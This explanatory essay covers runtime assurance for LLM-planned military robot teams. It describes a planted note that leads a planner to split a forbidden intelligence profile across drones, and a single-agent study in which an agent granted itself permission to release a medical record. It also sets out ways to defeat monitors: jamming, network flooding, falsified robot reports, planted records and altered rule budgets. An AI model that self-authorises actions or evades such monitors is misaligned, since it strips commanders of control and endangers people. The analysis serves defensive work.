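A monitor can detect a violation spread across several robots if it receives reports from the whole team and checks them against a team-level rule. Checking each robot separately isn't enough, because an authorisation gate would accept every action in a forbidden plan if each robot's signed mission permitted its own part. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, a July 2026 paper by Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, tests a team-level monitor on a simulated surveillance mission. The monitor found every violation when all the reports arrived. It found fewer when reports were missing, but it never wrongly reported that no violation had occurred.

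### Four permitted actions and one forbidden result

The simulated team has three drones and a ground vehicle. Its orders are to watch two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone and not assemble a complete intelligence profile of a protected installation, Facility X, without command approval. One drone retrieves a note that an enemy planted among the mission's intelligence. The planning software treats the note as guidance and divides the forbidden task among the robots. One drone records the installation's coordinates, another photographs it, the third gathers information on its communications, and the ground vehicle maps the access routes.

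Each robot's own rules permit its part in the collection. It uses an authorised sensor and transmits at most 300 bytes, which is below its individual limit. But together the four robots collect everything in the forbidden profile. Their combined radio traffic also exceeds a team limit, and one drone enters a sensitive zone without authorisation, so the mission contains three incidents.

In one test, a real language model read the order and the note and wrote these actions for the robots. Text that reached one planner therefore affected the whole team, as text in the shared prompt did in the household tests by Nagaraja and colleagues. A false rule in a policy store could presumably split a violation across several robots in the same way. The monitor would treat both cases alike because it checks what the robots do, not why the planner chose those actions.

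A commander could keep the robots from completing the profile without a team monitor by forbidding every robot to map the access routes. But that would also stop a robot from mapping them for a legitimate reason, such as planning its own way past the installation. The team rule instead lets the robots collect any three of the four parts.

### Monitors on the robot, in the squad and for the mission

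A runtime monitor is software that checks a running system's actions against formally stated rules. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues place monitors at three levels. Each robot has a monitor that checks its sensors, tasks, local limits and entry into restricted areas. A squad coordinator, a computer serving a group of nearby robots, checks, for example, how many of them are in one zone or whether two have the same task. The mission monitor combines the results and checks the rules that apply to the whole team.

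To test the squad level, the researchers divided the four parts of the profile between two squads. The first squad collected coordinates, imagery and communications data, and the second collected the access routes. Neither squad's coordinator had a violation to report, but the mission monitor combined the two partial profiles and detected the complete profile.

All three levels work from event records. Each record contains an ID number, a time, the robot's name, the kind of event (such as collecting, transmitting or entering a zone) and details such as the target. When the mission monitor detects a violation, it identifies the robots involved and the records that together prove it. It identified exactly the right robots in all six violations for which the responsible robots were known.

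*Distributed Monitoring of Robot Swarms with Swarm Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) describes an older approach that needs no mission computer. The robots jointly check a feature of the whole swarm, such as whether its average position has reached a region in time, and calculate a level of confidence in the answer. This could be useful when robots can't contact headquarters. But the swarm's average position doesn't show which robots have photographed an installation, so checking the package rule requires records of individual actions.

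### The two rules

Let F be the protected installation, t the present time and W the length of the period that the monitor looks back over. Let X be the set {coordinates, imagery, communications, access routes}. The package rule is broken when

for every x in X, some robot a has collect(a, x, F, [t − W, t]), and there is no authorised(F, [t − W, t]).

The condition is met when the team has collected all four parts within the period without a commander's authorisation. The parts can come from one robot or several. Repeats don't count, so a second photograph can't replace missing access routes. If the rules of engagement allow collection but forbid sending the profile, the monitor can use a variant of the condition that also requires a transmission about F.

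The choice of W, how far back the monitor looks, matters because an enemy can have the robots collect the parts slowly. If they collect one part every 20 minutes, an hour passes between the first part and the fourth, so a 30-minute window never includes all four. Looking back over the whole mission solves this but requires storing more records. The paper acknowledges that an enemy could still spread the collection over several missions.

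The emissions rule limits how much the team transmits, since radio signals can give away its presence. With A as the set of robots and B as the team's budget, the rule is broken when

Σ emit(a, [t − W, t]) > B, summed over every robot a in A.

The monitor adds up the bytes that all the robots sent during the period and compares the total with the budget. (Bytes are a rough substitute for detectability, which also depends on a transmitter's power and direction.)

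### Dividing 1,200 bytes

Suppose each robot is allowed to send up to 500 bytes, and the whole team up to 900. An attack makes the team send 1,200 bytes, split equally among the robots.

| Robots | Bytes from each | Robot limit of 500 | Team limit of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | Broken | Broken |
| 3 | 400 | Kept | Broken |
| 4 | 300 | Kept | Broken |
| 6 | 200 | Kept | Broken |

With three or more robots, every share is below 500 bytes, so only the team rule detects the violation. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues conclude that the two limits together constrain the attacker, but the table shows that the total is always above 900 bytes, so the team rule alone detects every split, including the one between two robots. The robot limit is still useful because a robot can enforce it without contacting anyone. An attacker who kept the total to 900 bytes and divided it equally among at least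 two robots would break neither limit.

A force could also give each of four robots a limit of 225 bytes. The team could then never send more than 900 bytes in total, even with every link to headquarters down. But a robot with an urgent 400-byte report couldn't send it all, even if the other three had sent nothing.

### Why a finding isn't enough

In the four-robot case, suppose an enemy jams one robot's reports to the monitor. The monitor receives reports of only three 300-byte transmissions, 900 bytes in total, which is within the budget. If it only adds up what it has received, it reports that the team kept the rule. This is a silent false all-clear, meaning a report that no rule was broken when one was and the evidence was missing.

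The July design avoids this by giving every verdict a finding and an evidence grade. The finding is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", and the evidence is graded as sound, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. The monitor changes "no violation" to "unknown" if the evidence is anything less than sound. A finding of "violation" stands even when some evidence is missing, provided the available records are enough to prove it.

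Applied to the emissions example with one robot's reports missing, the rule gives these results:

| Robots | Bytes the monitor knows about | Simple addition | Two-part verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | No violation | Unknown |
| 3 | 800 | No violation | Unknown |
| 4 | 900 | No violation | Unknown |
| 6 | 1,000 | Violation | Violation |

With six robots, the known total is already over the budget, and the missing report could only increase it.

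Missing evidence has the opposite effect on a rule that requires something to happen, such as the checkpoint planner's rule of keeping a robot at each gate. A recent, trustworthy report from a robot at the west gate proves that the gate has cover, even if other evidence is missing. If no report arrives from the west gate, the robot may have left or its radio may have failed, so an alarm about an empty gate would need complete evidence. The July design includes a similar check on sector coverage, which returns "unknown" when a group of robots stops reporting.

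### How software notices silence

Gaps in the record numbers show most losses, much as gaps in serial numbers do in the Sanremo procedure. But if a robot stops reporting altogether, no later record arrives to show a gap. To detect this, the system uses a clock at the mission computer that ticks once a second whether or not any robot is transmitting. It counts a robot as silent if the robot sends nothing for a set number of ticks.

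The researchers took this messaging system from their earlier work on networks of small devices. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026), part of that work, uses the same kind of clock to detect when a gateway, which relays reports from many devices, stops reporting. Its rule applies only to a gateway that has reported at least once. Detecting a squad that an enemy had jammed from the start would therefore require a different check, such as comparing the reports with a list of every squad on the mission.

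A longer time limit produces fewer false reports of silence but delays the detection of jamming. Across 300 simulated missions with uneven radio delays, a two-second limit produced about 2.9 false reports per mission. A five-second limit cut this to about 0.5, and the monitor detected jamming after roughly four seconds. A ten-second limit produced no false reports, but detection took about nine seconds. The monitor may have no reason to withhold an all-clear until the limit passes, so a commander who reads its verdict before then could still be misled.

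### The fault tests

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues ran the attack once with every report arriving, once with one imagery report lost, and once with one drone jammed. They compared robot-level monitoring with two team monitors, a central one that combines reports without tracking what is missing and an evidence-aware one that does track what is missing.

| Monitoring | All reports arrive | One report lost | One drone jammed | Silent false all-clears |
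|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot level only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 found | 9 |
| Central | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found | 1 of 3 found | 3 |
| Evidence-aware | 3 of 3 found | 2 of 3 found, 1 unknown | 1 of 3 found, 2 unknown | 0 |

The central and evidence-aware monitors found the same six of nine incidents. The central monitor cleared the other three, while the evidence-aware monitor marked them as unknown. Tracking the evidence prevents a commander from acting on an unjustified all-clear, but it doesn't recover information lost to enemy jamming.

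The figure of nine for robot-level monitoring depends on how the missions were scored. Robot-level monitors can't express a team rule, so the researchers counted a mission-wide all-clear whenever every robot reported following its own rules. A careful commander wouldn't draw that conclusion from the reports. A single robot may also be able to detect one of the three incidents, because a drone that checked its own entry into restricted areas and received authorisations directly could probably detect that it had entered without one.

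The researchers then added three more attacks. In one, the team sent too much data. In another, too many drones entered the same airspace. In the last, the robots divided up a forbidden sequence of finding, classifying and locating a target and sharing the result. Across all four attacks, robot-level monitoring gave 18 silent false all-clears, the central monitor gave 9 and the evidence-aware monitor gave none. All nine of the central monitor's errors came from the runs with a fault, in which it had 12 chances to make one.

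These figures show that the design works as intended, but they don't show how often it would help in the field. The test events came from a mission generator, and the researchers chose the faults. In 500 randomised missions with one necessary report missing, the central monitor gave a false all-clear every time and the evidence-aware monitor never did. The logic guarantees these rates of 100% and 0% when a report that the rule needs is missing. The researchers ask readers to treat such results as controlled checks of the design, not as measurements of operational accuracy.

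Switching off the check for gaps in the numbering brought back the false all-clear after a lost report, and switching off the clock brought back both false all-clears caused by jamming. The central monitor would therefore have done much better with these two fairly simple additions.

In the simulator, the team monitor raised no false alarms on an ordinary mission or in seven legitimate situations that resembled attacks, such as collecting the full profile with approval or stopping after three parts. To get this result, the researchers had to correct one rule, the targeting rule, which originally made no exception for an authorised operation.

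They also ran the messaging system on real server software. When 10% of messages were dropped, the system sent them again until all 1,000 had arrived, and the typical delay rose from 3.7 to 42 milliseconds. When too many messages arrived, the system could either discard the oldest without notice or refuse new ones and raise an alert. If a force chose the first option, an enemy could hide evidence by flooding the network, which could undo much of the system's benefit.

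An enemy who can't cause a false all-clear may still be able to keep the verdict at "unknown" for hours by jamming one robot. The commander then has to hold the mission, send another robot to look, or accept the risk. If jamming is common, operators may get used to this verdict and stop acting on it.

### When the missing report is an approval

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues argue that lost reports can hide a violation but can't cause a false alarm. This is true of the emissions rule, because a missing report only makes the total smaller, but it isn't true in general of the package rule or the rule on entering a zone, which both make an exception for authorised actions. If a commander approves a drone's entry and the approval never reaches the monitor, the monitor records an entry without an approval, just as it would for a real violation.

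Their tests of legitimate missions with faults produced no false violations. But the faults they describe are a lost report and a silent robot, and they don't mention testing a lost approval. A simple fix is for the monitor to also check that none of the commander's messages are missing before it reports an unauthorised action. Otherwise, an enemy could jam headquarters and make an obedient robot appear to have broken its orders.

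Another weakness in the published rule on entering a zone is that it accepts an authorisation from any robot, although the software may be stricter. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, found this kind of weakness in a monitor for a single planning agent. Their agent could grant itself permission to release a casualty's medical record, and the monitor accepted it as genuine. They fixed this by counting only approvals from someone other than the agent. That fix would be too weak for a robot team, because one misled planner could approve another's action. A team's monitor should accept only approvals from people with the authority to give them.

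### Honest reports from known robots

The July results depend on two assumptions. The first is that a misled planner can't falsify the record of what its robot did, because separate software writes the record. The second is that no enemy can impersonate a robot. An intruder who controls a robot's computer might make both assumptions false.

The researchers tested one case of dishonest reporting, in which the robots sent 1,200 bytes but reported only 800, which is within the budget. A monitor that relied on their reports found nothing wrong, but an independent radio receiver measured the true total and exposed the difference. When the researchers jammed the receiver, the verdict became unknown. This check works for emissions because a radio signal can be measured from outside, but nobody outside a drone can easily tell whether its camera has saved a picture, so a robot that lied about its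 photographs could defeat the package rule.

Records of what software agents have done can be manipulated in a similar way. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied formal rules to recorded runs of office and banking agents. One rule flagged payments to anyone who hadn't appeared earlier in the account's records. Planting a single line that resembled such a record got past the rule in 94% of the runs that the rule had originally flagged. When the researchers limited the monitor to results from lookups the agent had actually made, the planted line never worked.

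That study also reports weaker results than the perfect scores in simulation. Five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one collection of recorded runs, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. The recordings didn't include approvals, so the monitor couldn't distinguish an authorised payment from an unauthorised one. The simulated surveillance mission had records of every approval, target and time because the researchers designed it that way. A military system without such records would probably have more false alarms.

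Physical tests are even rarer. The surveillance mission was also run with simulated flight dynamics and standard robot messaging software. The verdicts were the same, but no physical robots were used. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) tested a different monitor on one physical robot in a laboratory maze and left teams to future work.

### Which planners split the task?

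Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues mention a separate study in which they tried the attack on seven language-model planners. They don't cite it, and no separate paper appears to be public, so its models, number of trials and success rates are unknown. They report in general terms that some planners were much easier to mislead than others and that stronger models weren't consistently safer. Weaker open models complied. The strongest commercial models refused the explicit request but complied when it was less obvious.

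The monitor detected every violation that the planners split across the robots. A split counts as an attack when the robots collect all four parts, and the same four events trigger the rule, so detection is guaranteed once the monitor has the records and doesn't independently measure how well the monitor works. The planners' behaviour is more informative, because it suggests that a force shouldn't rely on a strong model's refusals to protect a team rule, although without the underlying figures it's hard to say how often those refusals would fail.

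### Detecting a violation and preventing one

The fourth part triggers the package rule, so the robots have already collected the complete profile when the alarm sounds. The commander can still stop them from sending it. An alarm after the event would be much less useful for a rule on the use of force.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues' monitor for a single agent checks each proposed action before it happens. It tries the action in a copy of the simulated world and lets the real action proceed only if no rule is broken. In 400 simulated medical missions, a simple planning program that didn't know the rules on sharing records broke them 77% of the time without the monitor and never with it. Deliveries of records fell from 100% to 85% with the monitor, because in some missions no permitted destination was reachable. Most missions in which the monitor blocked an action still ended in a permitted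 delivery.

In their first version, three of the agent's tools could place a record somewhere forbidden without going through the location check, so the agent could get around a correct rule by using a different tool. A robot team has many more such routes. A photograph could leave a drone as an image, as a written description or inside a status report, and the monitor would have to cover all of these routes.

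The same method could work for a team if each robot requested approval before acting. After allowing three parts of the profile, the mission computer would refuse the fourth. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) takes roughly this approach for industrial robots, treating a language model's output as a proposal that conventional software must check against the shared state of the mission. But a robot that needs approval can't act while an enemy is jamming its link, so it would need some actions approved in advance, like the authorisation gate's emergency actions. The pre-approved actions might include watching a road, but probably shouldn't include using force.

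### If someone corrupts the monitor's rules

The July paper assumes that an enemy can't alter the monitor. If someone did change its rules, the monitor would enforce the altered version. Suppose an intruder raises the emissions budget from 900 to 1,500 bytes. If the team then sends 1,200 bytes and every report arrives, the monitor returns "no violation" with sound evidence. The evidence grade covers only the robots' reports, not the rules, so it would make the commander more confident in a wrong answer.

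An intruder could also lower the budget to 300 bytes. Ordinary missions would then set off constant alarms, and operators might switch the monitor off.

The monitor therefore needs the same kind of protection as the signed missions in *AuthGuard-R*, and its rules should come from headquarters, not from the planner's policy store. The published verdict lists the rule, the robots and the supporting records, but not the rule's version. Adding a version number and a fingerprint of the rule's text would let an officer check the rule against the signed order and notice a changed budget.

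## What assurance would fielding require, and how much exists?

Assurance is documented evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use. For a robot team with a language-model planner, it has to cover the written rules as well as the machines. The United States has a detailed directive on autonomous weapons, but its latest public edition is older than these planners and doesn't mention rule files. The evidence for the available defences comes almost entirely from simulators and small tests.

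### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, dates from November 2012 and was last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new edition within 90 days and a review every year after that. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline was 3 September, but as of December there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update, so outsiders can check only the 2023 text.

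That text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Developers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, and must protect the system against tampering and cyber attack. Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. One exception, for supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden attack, might cover an armed checkpoint team.

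The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The published checkpoint robots watch, block roads and speak warnings, so a force could probably field a team like that without meeting any of these requirements. Fury destroyed a truck, so the directive would cover it, but the requirements depend on who chose the truck. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If the commander chose the truck, Fury would probably count as semi-autonomous, which still requires testing but generally not the senior approval.

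In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials apply this definition to the drone or munition, even though the software commanding it may select the target. They want the directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours the smaller change of tightening the definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

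The wider definition suits a planner better, because a false rule does damage before any weapon receives a task. But it would still leave out a planner that only stations unarmed robots, even though people can be killed if that planner leaves a gate unguarded.

Congress could also set requirements. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

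### Does a changed rule need a new review?

The 2023 directive requires new tests after any change to a system that has completed its initial operational testing. These include regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken a safety feature. A variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs senior approval again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally affect the potential for unintended engagements.

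It's unclear whether a rule file is part of the system for this purpose. If it is, every new rule of engagement requires new tests, but commanders change the rules during operations and can't wait for a Pentagon committee each time. If the file counts as information that the system uses, like a map or an operator's order, new rules require no new tests. But one new sentence could let a team use force against vehicles that it previously only reported, which is a bigger change than many software updates.

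An attacker's false rule goes through neither reading, because the attacker doesn't submit it for review. Reviewers therefore need a technical check, such as comparing the store with a signed list, to find out that anything has changed.

Testing each genuine change looks practical. The July timings of Solanki and colleagues imply a minimum of 17.5 seconds per mission. At that speed, running their 20 orders once would take about six minutes, and running each order ten times would take about an hour. A military that changed its rules daily could test every change this way and reserve the slower review by officers and lawyers for rules that permit more force.

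Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions have a separate legal duty under Article 36. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 prescribes no test method, cyber security standard or degree of human control, and doesn't mention changes after approval. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

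When a weapon's software reads a rule of engagement and acts on it, a new rule can change the system's behavior from what the original legal review assessed. A lawyer could still reasonably argue that the new rule only governs the use of an existing weapon, but the argument is weaker than it would be for a weapon whose software doesn't read the rules.

British and NATO policies put more weight on assurance throughout a system's life, as in JSP 936, the UK's 2024 directive on dependable AI in defence. British policy since 2022 has also been to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles call for testing of safety and security throughout a system's life, and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Continuing assurance would presumably cover a changed rule file, but the NATO principles are too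 general to specify which tests the changed file would need.

A newer US instruction is more relevant to how a false rule might enter by accident. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes requirements in force since 8 September 2026. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software.

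This approval requirement would probably apply if a force used a language model to translate an order into Datalog, because the result would be code. It might not apply if the model instead shortened the order into an English sentence for the policy store, even though the planner would act on that sentence.

### Test methods and the people to apply them

Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and some may be classified. No public version appears to exist. The Pentagon already has a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024.

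The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Policy poisoning is arguably such a modification. Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means", but a contract won't stop an intruder who has a password for the policy store.

More practical advice exists for securing the data itself. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies recommended tracking where AI data comes from, digitally signing changes to it, and using cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered it. These measures could apply to a policy store, though the agencies wrote the advice for AI data in general, not for rules of engagement.

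The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's digital and systems engineering policies had no specific processes to ensure that testing follows leading practices (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). The audit covered weapons generally.

A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), examined the department's guidance on responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports some of their answers. Six officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously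 monitor the project after deployment.

Ten projects can't represent all 378, and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters for a planner because somebody could add a false rule long after the system had passed its tests. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the office responsible for the guidance had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April.

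Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's newest programme for autonomous systems, relies more on performance in use than on documents. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands, and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

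Exercises can reveal problems that documents miss, such as a radio that fails in a valley, but they test a team's resistance to policy poisoning only if somebody poisons the policy store during the exercise. Combat is a poor substitute for such a test because the first evidence of a false rule might be an attack on the wrong vehicle.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has two relevant programmes. SABER is meant to develop ways for teams of friendly attackers to probe AI-enabled battlefield systems. ASIMOV is meant to produce benchmarks for measuring how autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations. Neither appears to have published results that a buyer could use to judge a planner.

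### What would a human approver see?

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the department's unpublished targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If the officer is distracted, an action that is only monitored still goes ahead, whereas one that requires approval does not.

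Even an attentive approver may not be able to tell from a plan that a rule behind it is false. These examples assume that the approver sees only each robot's task and destination:

| Corruption | What the plan shows | What the approver would also need |
|---|---|---|
| A false rule gathers the robots at one gate | Every robot has the same destination | Knowledge that other gates need cover |
| A false rule drops the need to confirm hostile intent | An armed robot has a truck as its target | The genuine rule and the evidence about the driver |
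| Someone deletes the restriction on crossing the river | A drone has a destination on the far bank | A map that marks the border |
| A false rule forbids blocking the west road | No robot goes to the road | The rule that caused the refusal |
| A false rule loosens the conditions for force when communications fail | Nothing unusual | The instructions for lost communications |

The false permission in the second row is the hardest to judge, because attacking the truck would be proper if sensors had confirmed hostile intent. An approver who assumes that the planner checked this has no reason to object. Showing the retrieved rules next to the plan, with the issuing officer and date of each, would help. Yorkman and Reith consider human review indispensable and recommend features that trace the sources of a model's output. They also warn that users may accept false information without checking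 it because the model sounds confident.

The officer also has little time to review a plan. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers 300 metres in about 22 seconds. If planning takes 4 seconds, roughly the time the fastest April model needed for a whole order, the officer has at most 17 seconds to read the plan, check the rules and decide. If planning takes 17.5 seconds, which is possible given the July timings, the officer has about 4 seconds.

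Human review is better at ending a long attack than at stopping its first effect. Suppose an officer has a 50% chance of noticing each corrupted plan, independent of the others. The first corrupted plan would have a 50% chance of getting through, but the officer would have a 97% chance of noticing at least one of the first five (1 − 0.5⁵). Real checks aren't independent, because an officer who misunderstands the rule will probably make the same mistake each time.

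No public experiment appears to have measured how often operators notice a plan based on a false rule. Such an experiment could use the checkpoint simulator, showing some operators only the plan and others also the rules and who issued them. Researchers would need to include many plans based on genuine rules, because operators who expect an attack every time will check plans more carefully than an operator at the end of a night shift.

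### The Stanford memo and the cost of delay

*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo by Solomon, proposes binding US rules for military language models. The rules would bar a model from independently using force, nominating targets, changing rules of engagement or starting a crisis-sensitive plan. For strategic and crisis-sensitive uses, an officer of at least lieutenant colonel or equivalent rank would have to approve the output. A log would record the prompt, the output and a short justification.

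With the prompts on record, investigators could search for every order whose prompt contained a false rule. The ban on models changing rules of engagement would also prevent a model from turning an order into a database entry without human approval, but it wouldn't stop an insider from typing a false rule into the database.

Solomon would also require pre-deployment tests for prompt injection, jailbreaks, tool misuse and poisoning. A new Pentagon committee would keep a registry of the tests, make unannounced inspections and be able to suspend systems. Whoever approved a model's recommendation would be legally and ethically responsible for the outcome. That would discourage officers from blaming the machine, but it seems unfair to an officer who never saw the false rule behind the recommendation. Her proposal would be stronger if it required the system to show approvers the rules that shaped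 each recommendation.

She expects commanders to object that approvals and logs slow them down, contractors to worry about trade secrets, and some politicians to fear that regulation will help rival countries. To address the commanders' objection, she proposes putting military leaders on the oversight committee. This might improve the rules, but it doesn't give an officer more time when a truck is approaching, and she offers no faster procedure for emergencies.

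Bondar and Mande argue more forcefully against delay. They write that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already using autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. Carrying out a strike there with one small drone can take three to six people, and Bondar and Mande say human operators won't be able to keep up with the amount of data or the pace of decisions in future fighting.

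They are right that delay does harm. A force that keeps soldiers at a checkpoint because its robots are still awaiting approval exposes those soldiers to danger. But they recommend experimenting now in military training and exercises, with systematic evaluation of where systems fail. That is a reason to start testing sooner and doesn't justify fielding an untested planner.

A force could spend more time reviewing the rules than approving most actions. Two officers might spend half an hour on a new permission, because one false sentence could affect most later missions. The planner could then send a drone to look at a vehicle without asking anyone, but an officer would still have to decide on any use of force. Urgent restrictions, such as an order to stop firing, would take effect immediately and get a full review afterwards.

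### An assurance argument for one checkpoint team

Suppose a force wants to field the July checkpoint team, with its six robots and five gates, and adds a signed rule list, an authorisation gate and a team-level monitor. Its main claim might be that corrupting the policy store cannot make a robot act outside its commander's current orders. That claim would not cover attackers who have stolen the headquarters' signing key or tampered with the authorisation gate, nor would it cover whether the planner's tasks are sensible.

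Five smaller claims would support it:

| Claim | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rule origin: every rule in the store matches the current signed list | Established methods for signing software updates | A test on a planner's store, and a check that each entry matches the original order |
| Retrieval: every restriction relevant to an order reaches the planner | None; in the July experiment false rules could push out genuine ones | A count of missing restrictions, with and without an attack |
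| Authorisation: no robot acts outside its signed mission | The gate in *AuthGuard-R* rejected all 109 unauthorised actions in its model trials | Tests with physical robots, and a count of legitimate actions that it blocks |
| Monitoring: a violation by the team produces an alarm or an "unknown" verdict | Simulated surveillance missions with planned faults | Tests with physical robots, including a captured one that sends false reports |
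| Recovery: the commander can stop the team, restore the rules and find the affected missions | A test on one robot that suspends suspicious commands | Any test after policy poisoning |

The retrieval claim has the least support, so the main claim shouldn't depend on it. If the gate enforces all the binding rules, a restriction that the retriever misses can lead to a bad proposal but not to an unauthorised action. The force could also stop selecting rules and give the planner all 60. At an average of 20 words each, they would total 1,200 words, which current small models can read in one prompt. Planning would take longer, and a false rule could still mislead the model, but it could no longer keep a genuine one out of the prompt.

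There is nearly as little evidence on recovery. *SHIELD* describes a physical robot on which a local language model compares incoming commands with the original mission. If a command doesn't fit, the robot suspends operations until it can re-establish secure communication, or continues under settings chosen in advance. The published summary calls the approach practical but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. *SHIELD* also concerns commands sent over a compromised link, whereas a false rule at the command post could change the mission before the robot receives it.

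To recover at the checkpoint, the commander would first send the robots to safe positions approved in advance. An administrator would compare the store with the signed list, delete the false rule, and search the prompt log for missions that used it. Someone would have to check what those missions had left behind, such as an uncovered gate or a false status report in the planner's memory. The team should reload the signed rules, rerun its test orders and return to work only after these checks.

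Nobody has published how long this takes. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from adversarial attacks, but the term doesn't appear in any of its public orders.

The force also needs to check whether the supporting claims could fail together. The gate and the monitor may both rely on a robot's reported position, so an enemy who falsifies it could get a drone past the gate and hide the violation from the monitor. If each missed 2.7% of violations and their failures were independent, both would miss the same violation about 0.07% of the time (0.027²). Because the same false position could mislead both, the rate could be as high as 2.7%.

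### What 109 rejections prove

A perfect score leaves room for failures that the test didn't happen to include. If a gate lets through an unauthorised action with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The 109 rejections in *AuthGuard-R* give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/109), or about 2.7%, on the rate at which unauthorised actions get through. If that were the true rate, an enemy who made 100 independent attempts would have a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

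Lower limits need many more trials. The last column assumes that each trial is a whole mission lasting 17.5 seconds in the simulator:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | 2.7% | 32 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 1.5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 15 hours |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 6 days |

Writing thousands of trials that differ from one another in the ways that real missions and attacks do is therefore a much bigger obstacle than computer time. The 109 rejections covered only five kinds of change to a mission. If the gate always stops some kinds of change and never stops others, repeating the same kind adds almost no information. The trials would then count as five observations instead of 109, and the upper limit would rise to about 45%, even if those five were a random sample of all possible kinds.

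An adaptive attacker searches for an action that the gate wrongly allows, rather than sampling at random, and can then reuse it until somebody repairs the gate. Even the adaptive attacks in *AuthGuard-R* targeted the planner, not the gate, so the 2.7% limit doesn't apply to an enemy who searches the gate for weaknesses.

The gate is conventional software, so testers can get better evidence than sampling provides. Suppose a simplified mission has six robots, five gates, four possible actions, a permission that is current or expired, and a battery above or below its limit. A tester can try all 480 combinations (6 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 2). For larger missions, engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the code rejects everything outside the signed limits. In both cases, the signed limits and the robot's reported position could still be wrong.
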